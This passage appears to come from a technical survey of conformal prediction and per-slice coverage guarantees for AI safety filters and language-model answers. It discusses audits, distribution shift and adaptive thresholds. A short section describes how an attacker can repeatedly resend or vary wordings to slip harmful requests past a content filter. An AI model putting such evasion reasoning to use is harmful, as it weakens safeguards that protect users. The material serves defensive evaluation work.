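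Bonferroni counts each slice as a separate chance of error, so its margins are wider than necessary when slices overlap. Cherian and Candès checked prediction sets with 90% marginal coverage on 1,275 overlapping intervals of a single input. Under Bonferroni, with normally distributed errors, each bound would need a margin of 3.95 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a single interval. But two intervals that share most of their examples also share most of their sampling error. The bootstrap accounts for this by recomputing all the intervals on each new sample. If all 1,275 intervals contained the same examples, the bootstrap margin would be the same as for a single interval. With 4,000 examples, the audit showed at 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

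### Certifying and flagging

An evaluator can certify a slice if its upper bound is below the tolerated failure rate. All the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of issuing any false certificate is at most δ. Cherian and Candès also give a version that only decides whether each slice passes, which is less informative but easier to compute for some infinite classes.

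They use a weaker standard for flagging bad slices than for certifying good ones, because a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a false certificate can hide a real failure. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The evaluator computes a p-value for each of m slices, which measures how surprising the slice's failures would be if its true failure rate were within the tolerance. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the allowed false discovery rate, and flags the k slices with the smallest p-values.

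Cherian and Candès applied this to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Cherian and Candès looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average, and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

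### Guarantees that hold only in large samples

All of these guarantees are asymptotic, and none of the theorems gives a sufficient sample size. As the number of examples grows, the probability that all the bounds hold converges to the promised level if the loss is bounded and the class has a finite VC dimension. The proof for flagging needs more assumptions, including a finite list of slices that aren't vanishingly small. The slices must also be disjoint unless the outcome is pass or fail.

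In simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously in 90% of trials did so in 82% to 84% of trials with 100 examples and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Another simulation was set up so that every certificate would be false, and the evaluator allowed a 10% chance of issuing at least one. The actual rate was 17% with 400 examples and 9.5% with 1,600.

Even with large samples, the audit was insensitive to small margins. In a test with 1,600 examples, the bounds certified only 5.5% of the intervals whose true coverage was at least 90%.

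The bootstrap also works poorly for very rare failures. If the test data contain no failures, samples drawn from them won't either, so the basic version of the method gives an upper bound of 0% for every slice, while the Clopper-Pearson bound for 100 tests without a failure is 3.0%. An evaluator who expects few failures and has a finite list of slices is better off with exact bounds and a Bonferroni correction.

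*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated sampling with a single calculation. To test a proposed set of failure rates, one for each of m groups, the evaluator reweights the test results until the weighted failure rates match the proposal. If the weights must be far from equal, the proposal fits the data poorly. Tang and colleagues measure this distance from equal weights with a likelihood ratio, and prove that in large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. The confidence region contains every set of rates that passes the test.

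In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 2,000 examples and a 95% target, the region contained the true values in 93.7% to 95.1% of trials, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. The bootstrap's coverage was still near 90% with 8,000 examples and two groups. This is hard to reconcile with its convergence theorem, so the gap may partly reflect how they implemented it. With ten groups and 4,000 examples, a simplified version of their method finished the simulation in about two seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes.

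The new method covers only a finite number of groups, and its theorem on flagging requires them to be disjoint. It also can't handle a group with no observed failures, because the region then contains only a failure rate of 0%.

Tang and colleagues' definition of certification is a more serious problem. They certify a model as fair if the test fails to reject the hypothesis that no group deviates from the target. A small test set makes rejection unlikely and therefore makes certification easier. Suppose a filter misses 15% of harmful requests in a slice, and an evaluator uses 20 requests to test whether the rate is 5%. An exact test at the 5% level would fail to reject that rate 65% of the time. Cherian and Candès instead require evidence that the failure rate is below the tolerance, so a small sample makes certification harder.

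### Worst-slab coverage

Some researchers search for uneven coverage mainly to compare methods. A common measure is worst-slab coverage, one of the checks that Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020) introduced in *Knowing what you know* to test whether prediction sets do better than marginal coverage. It represents each input as a list of numbers and picks many random directions in that space. For each direction, a slab contains all inputs between two parallel planes perpendicular to it. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest observed coverage in any slab, across all the directions picked, that contains at least a chosen share of the data.

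This has the same flaw as picking the worst of 200 clusters, because the search tends to select slabs where coverage is low by chance. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also describes an unbiased version, which chooses the slab on one part of the data and measures its coverage on another. The paper relies mainly on the original, biased version because it reveals possible weaknesses more effectively. That is reasonable for deciding where to look, but its result is not an estimate of coverage in any slice.

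Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, show how large the bias can be. They generated data with eight input features, only one of which affected the spread of the answers, and built two kinds of prediction sets. Standard conformal sets had uneven coverage, while sets built from the true distribution had 90% coverage at every input. With 1,500 test examples, measured worst-slab coverage was 74.0% for the standard sets and 79.0% for the sets built from the true distribution. The measure still gave misleading results for the latter with 50,000 examples.

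### Searching with a classifier

Braun and colleagues search differently, by training a classifier to predict failures from the input. If a system fails equally often on every kind of input, the input doesn't help predict failures. They compare the classifier with a constant prediction equal to the target rate. The amount by which the classifier does better is the excess risk of the target coverage, which they measure by cross-validation so that the classifier never predicts results it was trained on.

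Their recommended version depends only on whether the classifier predicts a success rate above or below the target, 1−α, for each input. Let Z be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The excess risk is the average of Z − (1−α) over all inputs, with the sign reversed for inputs where the predicted success rate is below the target.

For example, a filter might meet its target miss rate of 5% on average but miss 25% of requests in a slice that makes up a tenth of harmful requests, and 2.8% of the rest. A classifier that recognises the slice perfectly has an excess risk of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2.2, or 4.0 percentage points, which is the average distance between the miss rate and the target. If the classifier recognises only half of the slice, the other half's contribution is subtracted instead of added, and the excess risk falls to 2.0 points. If it can't recognise the slice at all, the excess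 risk is zero.

Braun and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess risk never exceeds the true average distance, so a positive excess risk shows that coverage is uneven. The proof applies to the classifier's expected performance, but an estimate from a finite test set can be too high by chance, so it isn't a confidence bound.

The table shows results for the two kinds of prediction sets described above.

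| Measure | Sets with uneven coverage | Sets with 90% coverage at every input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True average distance from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 points |
| Excess risk | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Average distance from 90% across clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The clusters failed to detect the problem because they mixed inputs with high and low coverage. The choice of classifier also mattered on eight large real datasets. Predicting failures from clusters recovered on average 34% of the largest excess risk that any classifier found, while LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, recovered 69%. All these experiments used tables of numbers and categories. Braun and colleagues suggest using a strong text classifier for language data, but they didn't test one.

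### Why a failed search is not a certificate

In the filter example, the excess risk could be zero even if the filter missed a quarter of harmful requests in one slice. The excess risk is a lower bound on the problem, so a low value can mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier is weak. An evaluator needs an upper bound to certify a system.

More data and a better classifier reduce this risk but can't remove it. One system might fail at random on 5% of all prompts, while another always fails on a fixed 5% that have nothing recognisable in common. If no prompt appears twice in the test, their results look the same. The same obstacle prevents any method from guaranteeing coverage on every subset.

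An evaluator can still give a valid guarantee for slices that nobody has named. One way is to compute a bound that holds simultaneously for every slice in a stated class, as in Cherian and Candès's audit. Another, explained earlier, is to divide an upper bound on the overall failure rate by a minimum slice mass, which bounds the failure rate in every subset with at least that mass.

### Calibrating without named slices

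A developer can also use a search to improve the system's thresholds. The most direct way is to find slices on one part of the labelled data and calibrate a separate threshold for each on another part. To find the slices, the developer could fit a decision tree that predicts which harmful requests the classifier scores too low, and treat each leaf as a slice. Cherian and Candès suggest such trees for finding slices to flag. Because the slices are fixed before calibration, the usual guarantee for named slices applies to each, but the tree may miss the slices that matter.

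Other methods vary the threshold gradually across inputs. Cauchois and colleagues use one part of the data to train the classifier, a second to learn how its scores vary with the input, and a third to calibrate. In a filter, the second step might show that 95% of directly phrased harmful requests score above 0.6, while 95% of those presented as fiction score above only 0.3. Calibration then shifts both thresholds by the same amount, for example to 0.55 and 0.25. This guarantees marginal coverage for any sample size, even if the learned thresholds are bad. Cauchois and colleagues also prove that coverage at each input approaches the target as the data grow, if the learned scores and thresholds converge to the right values. They call this a strong assumption.

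Lee and Ren discuss a method by Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber that draws a random point near the new input and guarantees coverage given that point. The guarantee is exact, but it provides little direct information about coverage at the input itself. Lee and Ren's own method limits the root mean square of error rates across neighbourhoods. In experiments where coverage was already even, its prediction sets were about the same size as the standard method's.

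### Stochastic grouping

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) lets each input belong partly to several learned groups. The method is meant for medical predictions where sensitive attributes such as race may be unavailable.

The method learns a small number of typical score distributions, F₁ to F_K, and a set of weights for each input x that add up to one. The estimated distribution of scores at x is the weighted average

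F̂(s | x) = w₁(x)·F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)·F_K(s).

The weights come from a neural network that places each input at a random position in an abstract space and averages over many draws, hence "stochastic". The method then replaces each score s by F̂(s | x), its estimated percentile among scores for similar inputs. A score of 0.7 may be the 95th percentile for easy cases but the 60th for hard ones. Finally, the method applies ordinary split conformal prediction to the percentiles in a separate calibration set to get a single threshold.

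Zhong and colleagues prove that marginal coverage is at least 1−α however badly the method learns the distributions. For any slice G defined by the input, they prove that

coverage in G ≥ 1 − α − Δ_G,

where Δ_G is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the percentiles in G and those in the whole population, the same measure that limits the guarantee for clustered slices. If the learned distributions were exactly right, percentiles would be spread evenly in every slice and Δ_G would be zero. If Δ_G is 0.12 and the target is 90%, the guarantee for the slice is only 78%.

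As with clustered slices, the developer can't estimate this distance precisely from a few examples, and can't measure it at all for a slice nobody has identified. The theorem explains why better learning should help, but it doesn't guarantee a particular level of coverage in any slice.

The evidence that Δ_G is small in practice comes from experiments on four datasets with a 90% coverage target. The table gives the average distance between a group's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, with the average number of answers per prediction set in brackets. The last column shows whichever of the other methods had the smallest distance.

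| Dataset | One threshold | Stochastic grouping | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated heart patients | 14.5 (2.31) | 4.2 (2.23) | 4.5 (2.54) |
| Nursery school applications | 20.4 (2.17) | 11.8 (1.09) | 12.1 (1.85) |
| Hospital records | 27.1 (1.23) | 0.8 (1.11) | 0.5 (1.17) |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 (2.89) | 6.2 (2.22) | 6.3 (2.83) |

Stochastic grouping was much better than a single threshold and had smaller prediction sets than the best alternative on every dataset. On three datasets, its group coverage was closer to the target than the alternative's, but only by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. On the hospital records, the alternative was closer. On the nursery applications, group coverage was almost 12 points from the target on average, although overall coverage was 91.7%. For the tissue images, the groups were defined by the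 correct diagnosis, so the theorem about slices defined by the input doesn't apply.

The comparison with a single threshold may also be too favourable. On the nursery data, the single threshold's overall coverage averaged 84.2% over 20 runs. Standard conformal prediction should average at least 90% if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. Given the reported spread, a shortfall of almost six points is too large to be chance, so either the examples were not exchangeable or something was wrong with the baseline.

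## Slices whose proportions or content change

The guarantees described so far assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Once a filter is in use, this assumption can fail in three ways. The proportions of the slices can change while each slice stays the same, which is called mixture shift. The requests within a slice can change, for example if users start presenting harmful requests as fiction. Or the right answer to the same request can change, for example when a new fraud scheme makes a formerly innocent question suspicious.

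### Mixture shift

In an earlier example, a filter with one threshold for two languages missed 0.4% of harmful English requests and 32% of harmful Welsh ones. Welsh made up 5% of harmful requests, so the overall miss rate was 2%, within the 5% target. If the Welsh share rises above 15%, the overall miss rate exceeds 5%, even if the filter and the requests in each language stay the same.

The table compares this filter with the one that had separate thresholds, whose miss rates average 5.0% in English and 3.9% in Welsh.

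| Welsh share of harmful requests | Overall miss rate, one threshold | Overall miss rate, separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 16.2% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 25.7% | 4.1% |

The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the slices' rates, so if every slice's rate is at most α, the overall rate is too, even if the proportions change without the developer noticing. Similarly, if an evaluator reports simultaneous bounds of 2% for English and 8% for Welsh, the overall miss rate is at most 8% under any mixture of the two, and at most 3.2% if Welsh makes up 20%.

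This protection covers only the slices on the developer's list. If Breton requests arrive and nobody calibrated for Breton, nothing limits the miss rate on them. A listed slice can also lose its guarantee if the proportions inside it change. In the earlier example with overlapping slices, the jointly fitted thresholds missed 8% of Welsh malware requests and 12% of other Welsh requests. The average was 10% because the two cells were equally large. If other topics grow to three quarters of harmful Welsh requests, the Welsh miss rate rises to 11%. Separate thresholds for each cell would have kept it at 10%.

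### Reweighting when inputs change

Suppose a calibration set contains 200 harmful English requests, of which 180 are direct and 20 are presented as fiction, but after release half of such requests are presented as fiction. If the classifier tends to underrate the harm in requests presented as fiction, the threshold chosen on the calibration set is too lax.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration example a weight w(x). The weight is the density ratio, meaning how common an input like x is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration data. A direct request gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a fictional one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. For the filter, the developer then picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

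(weight of missed calibration requests + weight of the new request) / (weight of all calibration requests + weight of the new request) ≤ α.

The 200 calibration requests weigh 200 in total. For a new fictional request and a 5% target, the missed requests and the new one together may weigh at most 0.05 × 205 = 10.25. The new request weighs 5, which leaves 5.25 for missed calibration requests. The filter may therefore miss one fictional calibration request or nine direct ones, but not both. Without weights, it could miss any nine.

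The proof changes one step of the usual argument. If we know the n+1 requests but not which one is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. If the new request comes from a different distribution, the probability that it is a particular request x is proportional to w(x), because w(x) measures how much more likely x is under the new distribution than under the old one. Replacing the ordinary ranks with weighted ranks then gives coverage of at least 1−α.

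The method assumes that the right answer to a given input has the same distribution before and after the shift. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, because otherwise its density ratio is infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the answers without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift in the inputs. Weighting with the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

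(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example with fictional requests, this is 200²/556, so the 200 calibration requests are worth only about 72.

A developer can apply the same weighting inside each slice to preserve slice-wise guarantees, but small slices often have too little data for the filter to be useful. For example, 45 direct and five fictional Welsh requests have a total weight of 50. A new fictional request adds a weight of 5, which is about 9% of the new total of 55. This exceeds the 5% target, so the filter has to block every fictional Welsh request.

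### Estimating the density ratio

The developer usually has to estimate the density ratio, for example by training a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, the prompt's estimated density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A filter calibrated only on harmful requests needs the density ratio among harmful requests, but nobody has marked which of the new requests are harmful. If the chance that a given request is harmful hasn't changed, this ratio is proportional to the ratio among all requests, and the constant cancels out of the formula. The developer can therefore compare all new traffic with all the traffic from which the calibration requests came, without labeling the new requests. The developer can't do this if the harmful calibration requests came from a red team rather than from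 a larger body of traffic.

Errors in the weights can lower the guaranteed coverage. In *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) cite a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès on how much coverage can be lost when the weights are estimated. If the true and estimated weights both average 1 over the calibration distribution, the loss is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. If the developer thinks that 30% of harmful requests are fictional when the true figure is 50%, the estimated weights are 0.78 for non-fictional requests and 3 for fictional ones, instead of 0.56 and 5. The guaranteed coverage then falls from 95% to 75%.

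### Group-weighted conformal prediction

The estimation is much easier if only the proportions of known slices change. Every example in slice k then has the same density ratio, q_k/p_k, where q_k is the slice's share in use and p_k is its share in the calibration distribution. Bhattacharyya and Barber study this case. For a filter, their method picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

q₁ · (miss rate in slice 1) + … + q_K · (miss rate in slice K) ≤ α,

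with the miss rates measured on the calibration set. If a slice has no calibration examples, the method treats its miss rate as 100%. The developer has to know the new proportions but doesn't have to identify the slice of any individual request. Guaranteed coverage is slightly below 1−α, and reserving weight for the new request, as ordinary weighted conformal prediction does, wouldn't fix this.

This method restores the overall coverage guarantee but not the guarantees within each slice. Bhattacharyya and Barber point out that a slice-wise guarantee is strictly stronger but needs fairly large slices. Their method can work with small slices if there are many of them, so it suits a developer who has 100 slices with ten examples each and cares about average coverage.

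### When the new mixture is unknown

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, consider a developer who has labelled examples from each slice but doesn't know the new proportions. They train a domain classifier, which estimates the probability λ_k that a request comes from slice k. Applied to a filter, their first method chooses a threshold for each request by requiring that

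λ₁ · (misses₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 1) + … + λ_K · (misses_K + 1)/(n_K + 1) ≤ α,

where n_k is the number of calibration requests in slice k and misses_k is how many of them the threshold would miss. If the domain classifier is certain about every request, this reduces to one threshold per slice. A second method averages the λ values over all the test requests and uses the result to set a single threshold.

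Wang and colleagues state that the first method meets the overall target if the domain classifier gives the true probabilities. Their proof also relies on an unstated assumption that, once the classifier's output for the new request is fixed, the request is exchangeable with all the calibration requests in its slice. This assumption may fail because requests with the same classifier output may be harder than the rest of their slice.

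The guarantee can fail. Suppose harmful requests are split equally between fraud and malware, and the target miss rate is 10%. Some requests, such as those for phishing software, are ambiguous, and the domain classifier correctly gives them a 50% chance of belonging to each slice. The calibration set is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

| Type of request and rating | Per 100 fraud requests | Per 100 malware requests |
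| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous, rated 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ambiguous, rated 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Clear, rated 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| Clear, rated 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear, rated 0.9 | 85 | 80 |

For clear fraud requests, the method sets the threshold at 0.9, which would miss 10% of the whole fraud slice. For clear malware requests, it sets the threshold at 0.4, which would miss 10% of the whole malware slice. For ambiguous requests, it sets the threshold at 0.6, which would miss 5% of fraud and 15% of malware, or 10% on average. When each request gets its own threshold, the filter misses five clear fraud requests, ten clear malware requests and ten ambiguous ones, for a total of 25 out of 200, or 12.5%.

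The proof would work if scores within each slice were independent of the classifier's output. They aren't in the example, because half of the ambiguous fraud requests are rated 0.4 and none of the clear ones are. The second method largely avoids this problem because one request hardly affects the average of the λ values. In the example, it would use a threshold of 0.6 for every request and miss exactly 10%.

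However, the second method's proof requires the classifier's average estimates to match the true proportions in every mixture. If all the requests were about fraud, the classifier would still give the ambiguous tenth of them a 50% chance of being about malware, so it would estimate the malware share at 5% instead of zero. It would have to identify every request's slice with certainty to be right for every possible mixture. The assumption, which Wang and colleagues consider easy to satisfy, is approximately true for slices that software can reliably tell apart, such as most languages, but not for hazard categories with many borderline cases.

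Both methods kept coverage stable in experiments on 100 random mixtures of 26 ImageNet domains, with a 90% coverage target. With one of the image classifiers, an ordinary threshold gave an average coverage of 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between mixtures. The first method averaged 91.0% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the second averaged 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A threshold set for the hardest domain met the target in every mixture, but its coverage was far above 90%.

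### Similarity in place of known slices

Wang and colleagues' third method uses similarity when the calibration examples have no domain labels. For each new input, it keeps the most similar 5% or 10% of calibration examples and gives the closest ones the most weight. It assumes that similar inputs come from similar domains. Similarity isn't a density ratio, so the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply, and Wang and colleagues don't prove another one.

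They tested this method on answers by Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were wrong. The method was meant to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers as hallucinations, whatever the mix of question types. The calibration set had 1,638 questions, half from each dataset, and the proportions in the test sets varied at random.

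Average recall, the share of wrong answers flagged, was roughly on target with both ordinary and similarity-weighted thresholds. With similarity weighting, recall varied less between mixtures for all three uncertainty scores tested. This is encouraging, but trivia questions and mathematics problems are very easy to tell apart, so the experiment is weak evidence for slices that differ more subtly. Recall also doesn't show how many correct answers the method flagged.

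### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address a shift to a subject that may be missing from the calibration data. The developer needs labelled calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject. The method has four steps:

1. Convert every prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding.
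2. Train a classifier on the embeddings to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones, and use its output to estimate density ratios.
3. Weight the calibration scores by these ratios, and reserve some weight for the unseen score of a new prompt.
4. Compute one threshold for the whole batch.

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction would reserve the new prompt's own density ratio. If the new subject looks very different from the calibration data, that ratio can be so large that every prediction set contains every answer. Lin and colleagues instead reserve the largest weight of any calibration prompt. This keeps the prediction sets smaller but gives up the exact guarantee. They prove that

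coverage ≥ 1 − α − gap,

where the gap measures how far the scores of the heavily weighted calibration prompts and the new prompt are from being exchangeable. The developer can't measure the gap without labelled answers from the new subject. Lin and colleagues show that it is small if similar embeddings have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted prompts are close to the new one. This is another smoothness assumption about language, and a developer with unlabelled prompts can't check it.

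The tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and 16 older open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Each test used one of 17 subjects for calibration and another for evaluation, for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on some pairs for every model, and for several models it fell short on more than half the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and made severe shortfalls less common but didn't eliminate them. Its prediction sets were modestly larger.

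The largest gains came where ordinary coverage was worst. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift instead of enlarging every prediction set. But part of the gain probably comes from the reserved weight, which grows when a few calibration prompts dominate the weighting. If the effective sample size is 81, the reserve can reach 10% of the total weight, which is the entire error allowance. When Lin and colleagues reduced the reserve, coverage could fall below the target on pairs with a large shift.

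Wang and colleagues' domain classifier distinguishes between slices already in the calibration set, so it can't detect a new one. Lin and colleagues' classifier can detect a new subject, but the calibration scores may then be a poor guide to that subject.

### When the right answers change

All these repairs assume that the same input still has the same right answer, or at least a similar distribution of scores. Suppose a phrase that used to refer to a video game becomes slang for a drug. Requests containing the phrase look the same as before, so their density ratio is 1 and the threshold doesn't change, but some of them are now harmful.

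No method that sees only unlabelled requests can detect a change in meaning, because the data would look the same with or without the change. Similarly, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that when thresholds depend on the correct answer and the shift is unrestricted, no rule can recover the right threshold for every class without labels from the new distribution.

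The developer therefore needs fresh labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses labelled examples from the new distribution to restore marginal coverage but doesn't guarantee coverage in predefined groups. According to the paper, overall coverage can be 90% even if the prediction sets fail on every example from a new category.

To restore a guarantee in each slice, the developer needs fresh labels from each. With a 5% target, each slice again needs at least 19 labeled harmful requests for a guarantee that holds on average, or 59 for one that holds with 95% confidence.

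### When an adversary chooses the inputs

An attacker can make a guarantee irrelevant without changing the right answers or the proportions of the slices. If a filter misses 5% of harmful Welsh requests, an attacker who finds one of the missed requests can resend it, and the filter will miss it every time. Even if each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 50 wordings would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

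In principle, weighting could correct this change in inputs too. But the developer would have to know how often the attacker will use each wording, including wordings absent from the calibration set. The attacker can also change tactics once the filter changes, which makes the estimated density ratios out of date.

Even fresh labels from past attacks support a guarantee for future ones only if the two are similar. A red team's results are therefore evidence about attackers who use similar methods with similar effort.

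### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021, which adjusts the threshold after every outcome. For a filter, the update after each harmful request is

new threshold = old threshold − γ · (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the filter missed the request and 0 if it blocked it, and γ is a step size. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the threshold by 0.0095, which makes the filter stricter, and each block raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out 19 blocks.

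The guarantee comes from adding up all the updates. After T harmful requests, the total change in the threshold is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. The threshold can't drift far, because the filter loosens when it blocks everything and has no more misses, and tightens when it blocks nothing. If the threshold moves by at most about 1, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, that is ten percentage points after 1,000 harmful requests and one point after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of requests, including one chosen by an adversary.

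The guarantee covers the long-run average, not the next request. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 when attackers discover a wording that the classifier rates at 0.3. The filter misses the first 64 of these requests before its threshold is low enough to block them. Blocking the next 1,216 harmful requests would bring the average back to its target, but the first 64 would still have got through. A larger step size would make the threshold adapt faster, but would also make it fluctuate more when nothing had changed.

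As with other marginal guarantees, a filter could meet the long-run target by randomly choosing to block everything or nothing, and its misses could all fall in one slice.

The method also requires feedback on whether each harmful request got through. People may review blocked requests or investigate complaints, but a harmful request that passes unnoticed produces no feedback. The filter's misses are then undercounted, and it becomes too lax.

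### Online guarantees for each slice

If slices don't overlap, the developer can run a separate update for each. The error bound for a slice then depends on the number of harmful requests it contains. With a step size γ of 0.01 and 200 harmful Welsh requests, the bound allows a deviation of 50 percentage points, so it is useful only for much larger slices or larger step sizes.

For overlapping slices, *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) combines adaptive updates with the additive thresholds of Jung and colleagues. After a miss or a block, the method updates only the adjustments for the slices that contain the request. For example, a Welsh malware request changes the adjustments for Welsh and malware, but not for fraud.

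The earlier calculation then works for each slice. The total change in a slice's adjustment is γ times the difference between its expected and actual number of misses, so a limit on the adjustment also limits that difference. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, after T requests, the adjustment grows at most in proportion to √T, even if an adversary chooses the requests.

The average error in a slice therefore approaches zero only if the slice grows faster than √T. After a million requests, √T is 1,000. If a slice contains 10,000 of them, the bound on its average error is an unspecified constant times ten percentage points. If it contains 1,000, the bound is the same constant times 100 points, which may guarantee nothing. In the experiments, the adjustments stayed much smaller than the theorem allows. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a better bound holds when each request is either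 entirely inside or entirely outside a slice, but they couldn't prove it.

They also show that having no regret, a standard performance measure for online algorithms, doesn't guarantee the right coverage against an adversary. An algorithm has no regret if its average pinball loss is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed threshold. If it also has no regret among the rounds in which it used the same threshold, coverage is right at each threshold, under mild conditions on the scores. This rules out a filter that alternates between blocking everything and blocking nothing. An algorithm that satisfies this stronger condition within every slice has the multivalid coverage described earlier, but still only as an average over many rounds.

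### Tests on language models under shift

Kotte tested fixed and adaptive thresholds on language models that answer only when their confidence is high enough. When the data were split by date or source document, a fixed threshold violated its error target in 15 of 25 settings, and an adaptive threshold did so in only 1. But when the models were calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, such as TriviaQA and then NQ Open, both kinds of threshold violated a 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. The adaptive threshold did so at all seven step sizes tested.

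On the new datasets, the models would have got 40% to 84% of questions wrong if they had answered every question. By the abstention formula explained earlier, they had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of the questions to meet the target. The few runs that met it abstained on nearly every question.

The adaptive rule in these tests was also designed to keep errors at 10% of all questions, counting every abstention as a success, whereas the target was 10% of answers. A model that answers one question in ten and gets every answer wrong meets the first requirement but not the second. Even by the easier measure, the rule's error rate exceeded 10% in 11 of the 16 transfers at the main step size.

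The adaptive rule may also contain an error. The model answers when its confidence is at or above the threshold, but the printed formula lowers the threshold after an error, so the model answers more questions. After an abstention, the formula raises the threshold, so the model answers fewer. If the experiments used this formula, the threshold would tend to move to one extreme or the other. The rule's 14 failures are therefore not good evidence against adaptive conformal inference.

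### Anytime-valid monitoring

Kotte also tested a monitor that abstains until it has enough evidence that the error rate is within the target. Its guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning the monitor can check the evidence after every result without increasing the overall chance of a false certificate.

Monitors of this kind work like a series of bets that the error rate is below the target. Suppose the target is 10%, the failure probability δ is 10%, and the monitor starts with wealth 1. With a typical bet, each right answer multiplies its wealth by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55. If the chance of an error is always at least 10%, the bets make no money on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ = 10 is at most 10%. The monitor can therefore certify the system when its wealth reaches 10. That takes 48 right answers in a row, and each error cancels about 12 right answers.

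Kotte reports no violations by the monitor on the 16 transfers. The abstract describes the same result as certifying none of the 16. Both descriptions would be accurate if the monitor abstained throughout. On easier tasks, where the target was achievable, the monitor allowed the model to answer 65% to 97% of inputs.

The monitor needs to know whether the model's answer was right even when the model abstained. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on the answers it releases can't guarantee the target under arbitrary shift, unless it never releases an answer. A method that has released nothing has no way to distinguish a stream of questions the model would get right from one it would get wrong.

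Even with full feedback, the evidence is about past inputs. If the next question comes from a different source, 48 right answers to easy questions provide no evidence about it. A monitor can also accumulate wealth in common slices while the model fails in a rare one. To certify 20 slices separately with the same overall failure probability, the developer would need a monitor for each slice and a Bonferroni correction. Each monitor's wealth would have to reach 200, which takes at least 109 right answers in its slice.

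## Experiments on language-model answers

Most experiments with slice-wise guarantees for language models measure whether answers are correct, because researchers can check large numbers of answers against a key or a reference text. They show how uneven a model's errors can be across slices, and how much of its output a developer has to give up to make them more even.

### Deleting doubtful claims

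In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a conformal filter for long answers. A language model splits an answer into claims, each claim gets a confidence score, and the filter deletes claims that score below a threshold. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would delete every false claim. If the most confident false claim scores 0.8, the threshold has to be just above 0.8, and the filter also deletes every true claim with a lower score. Split conformal prediction then turns these thresholds into a single one that leaves no false claims in, say, 90% of new answers.

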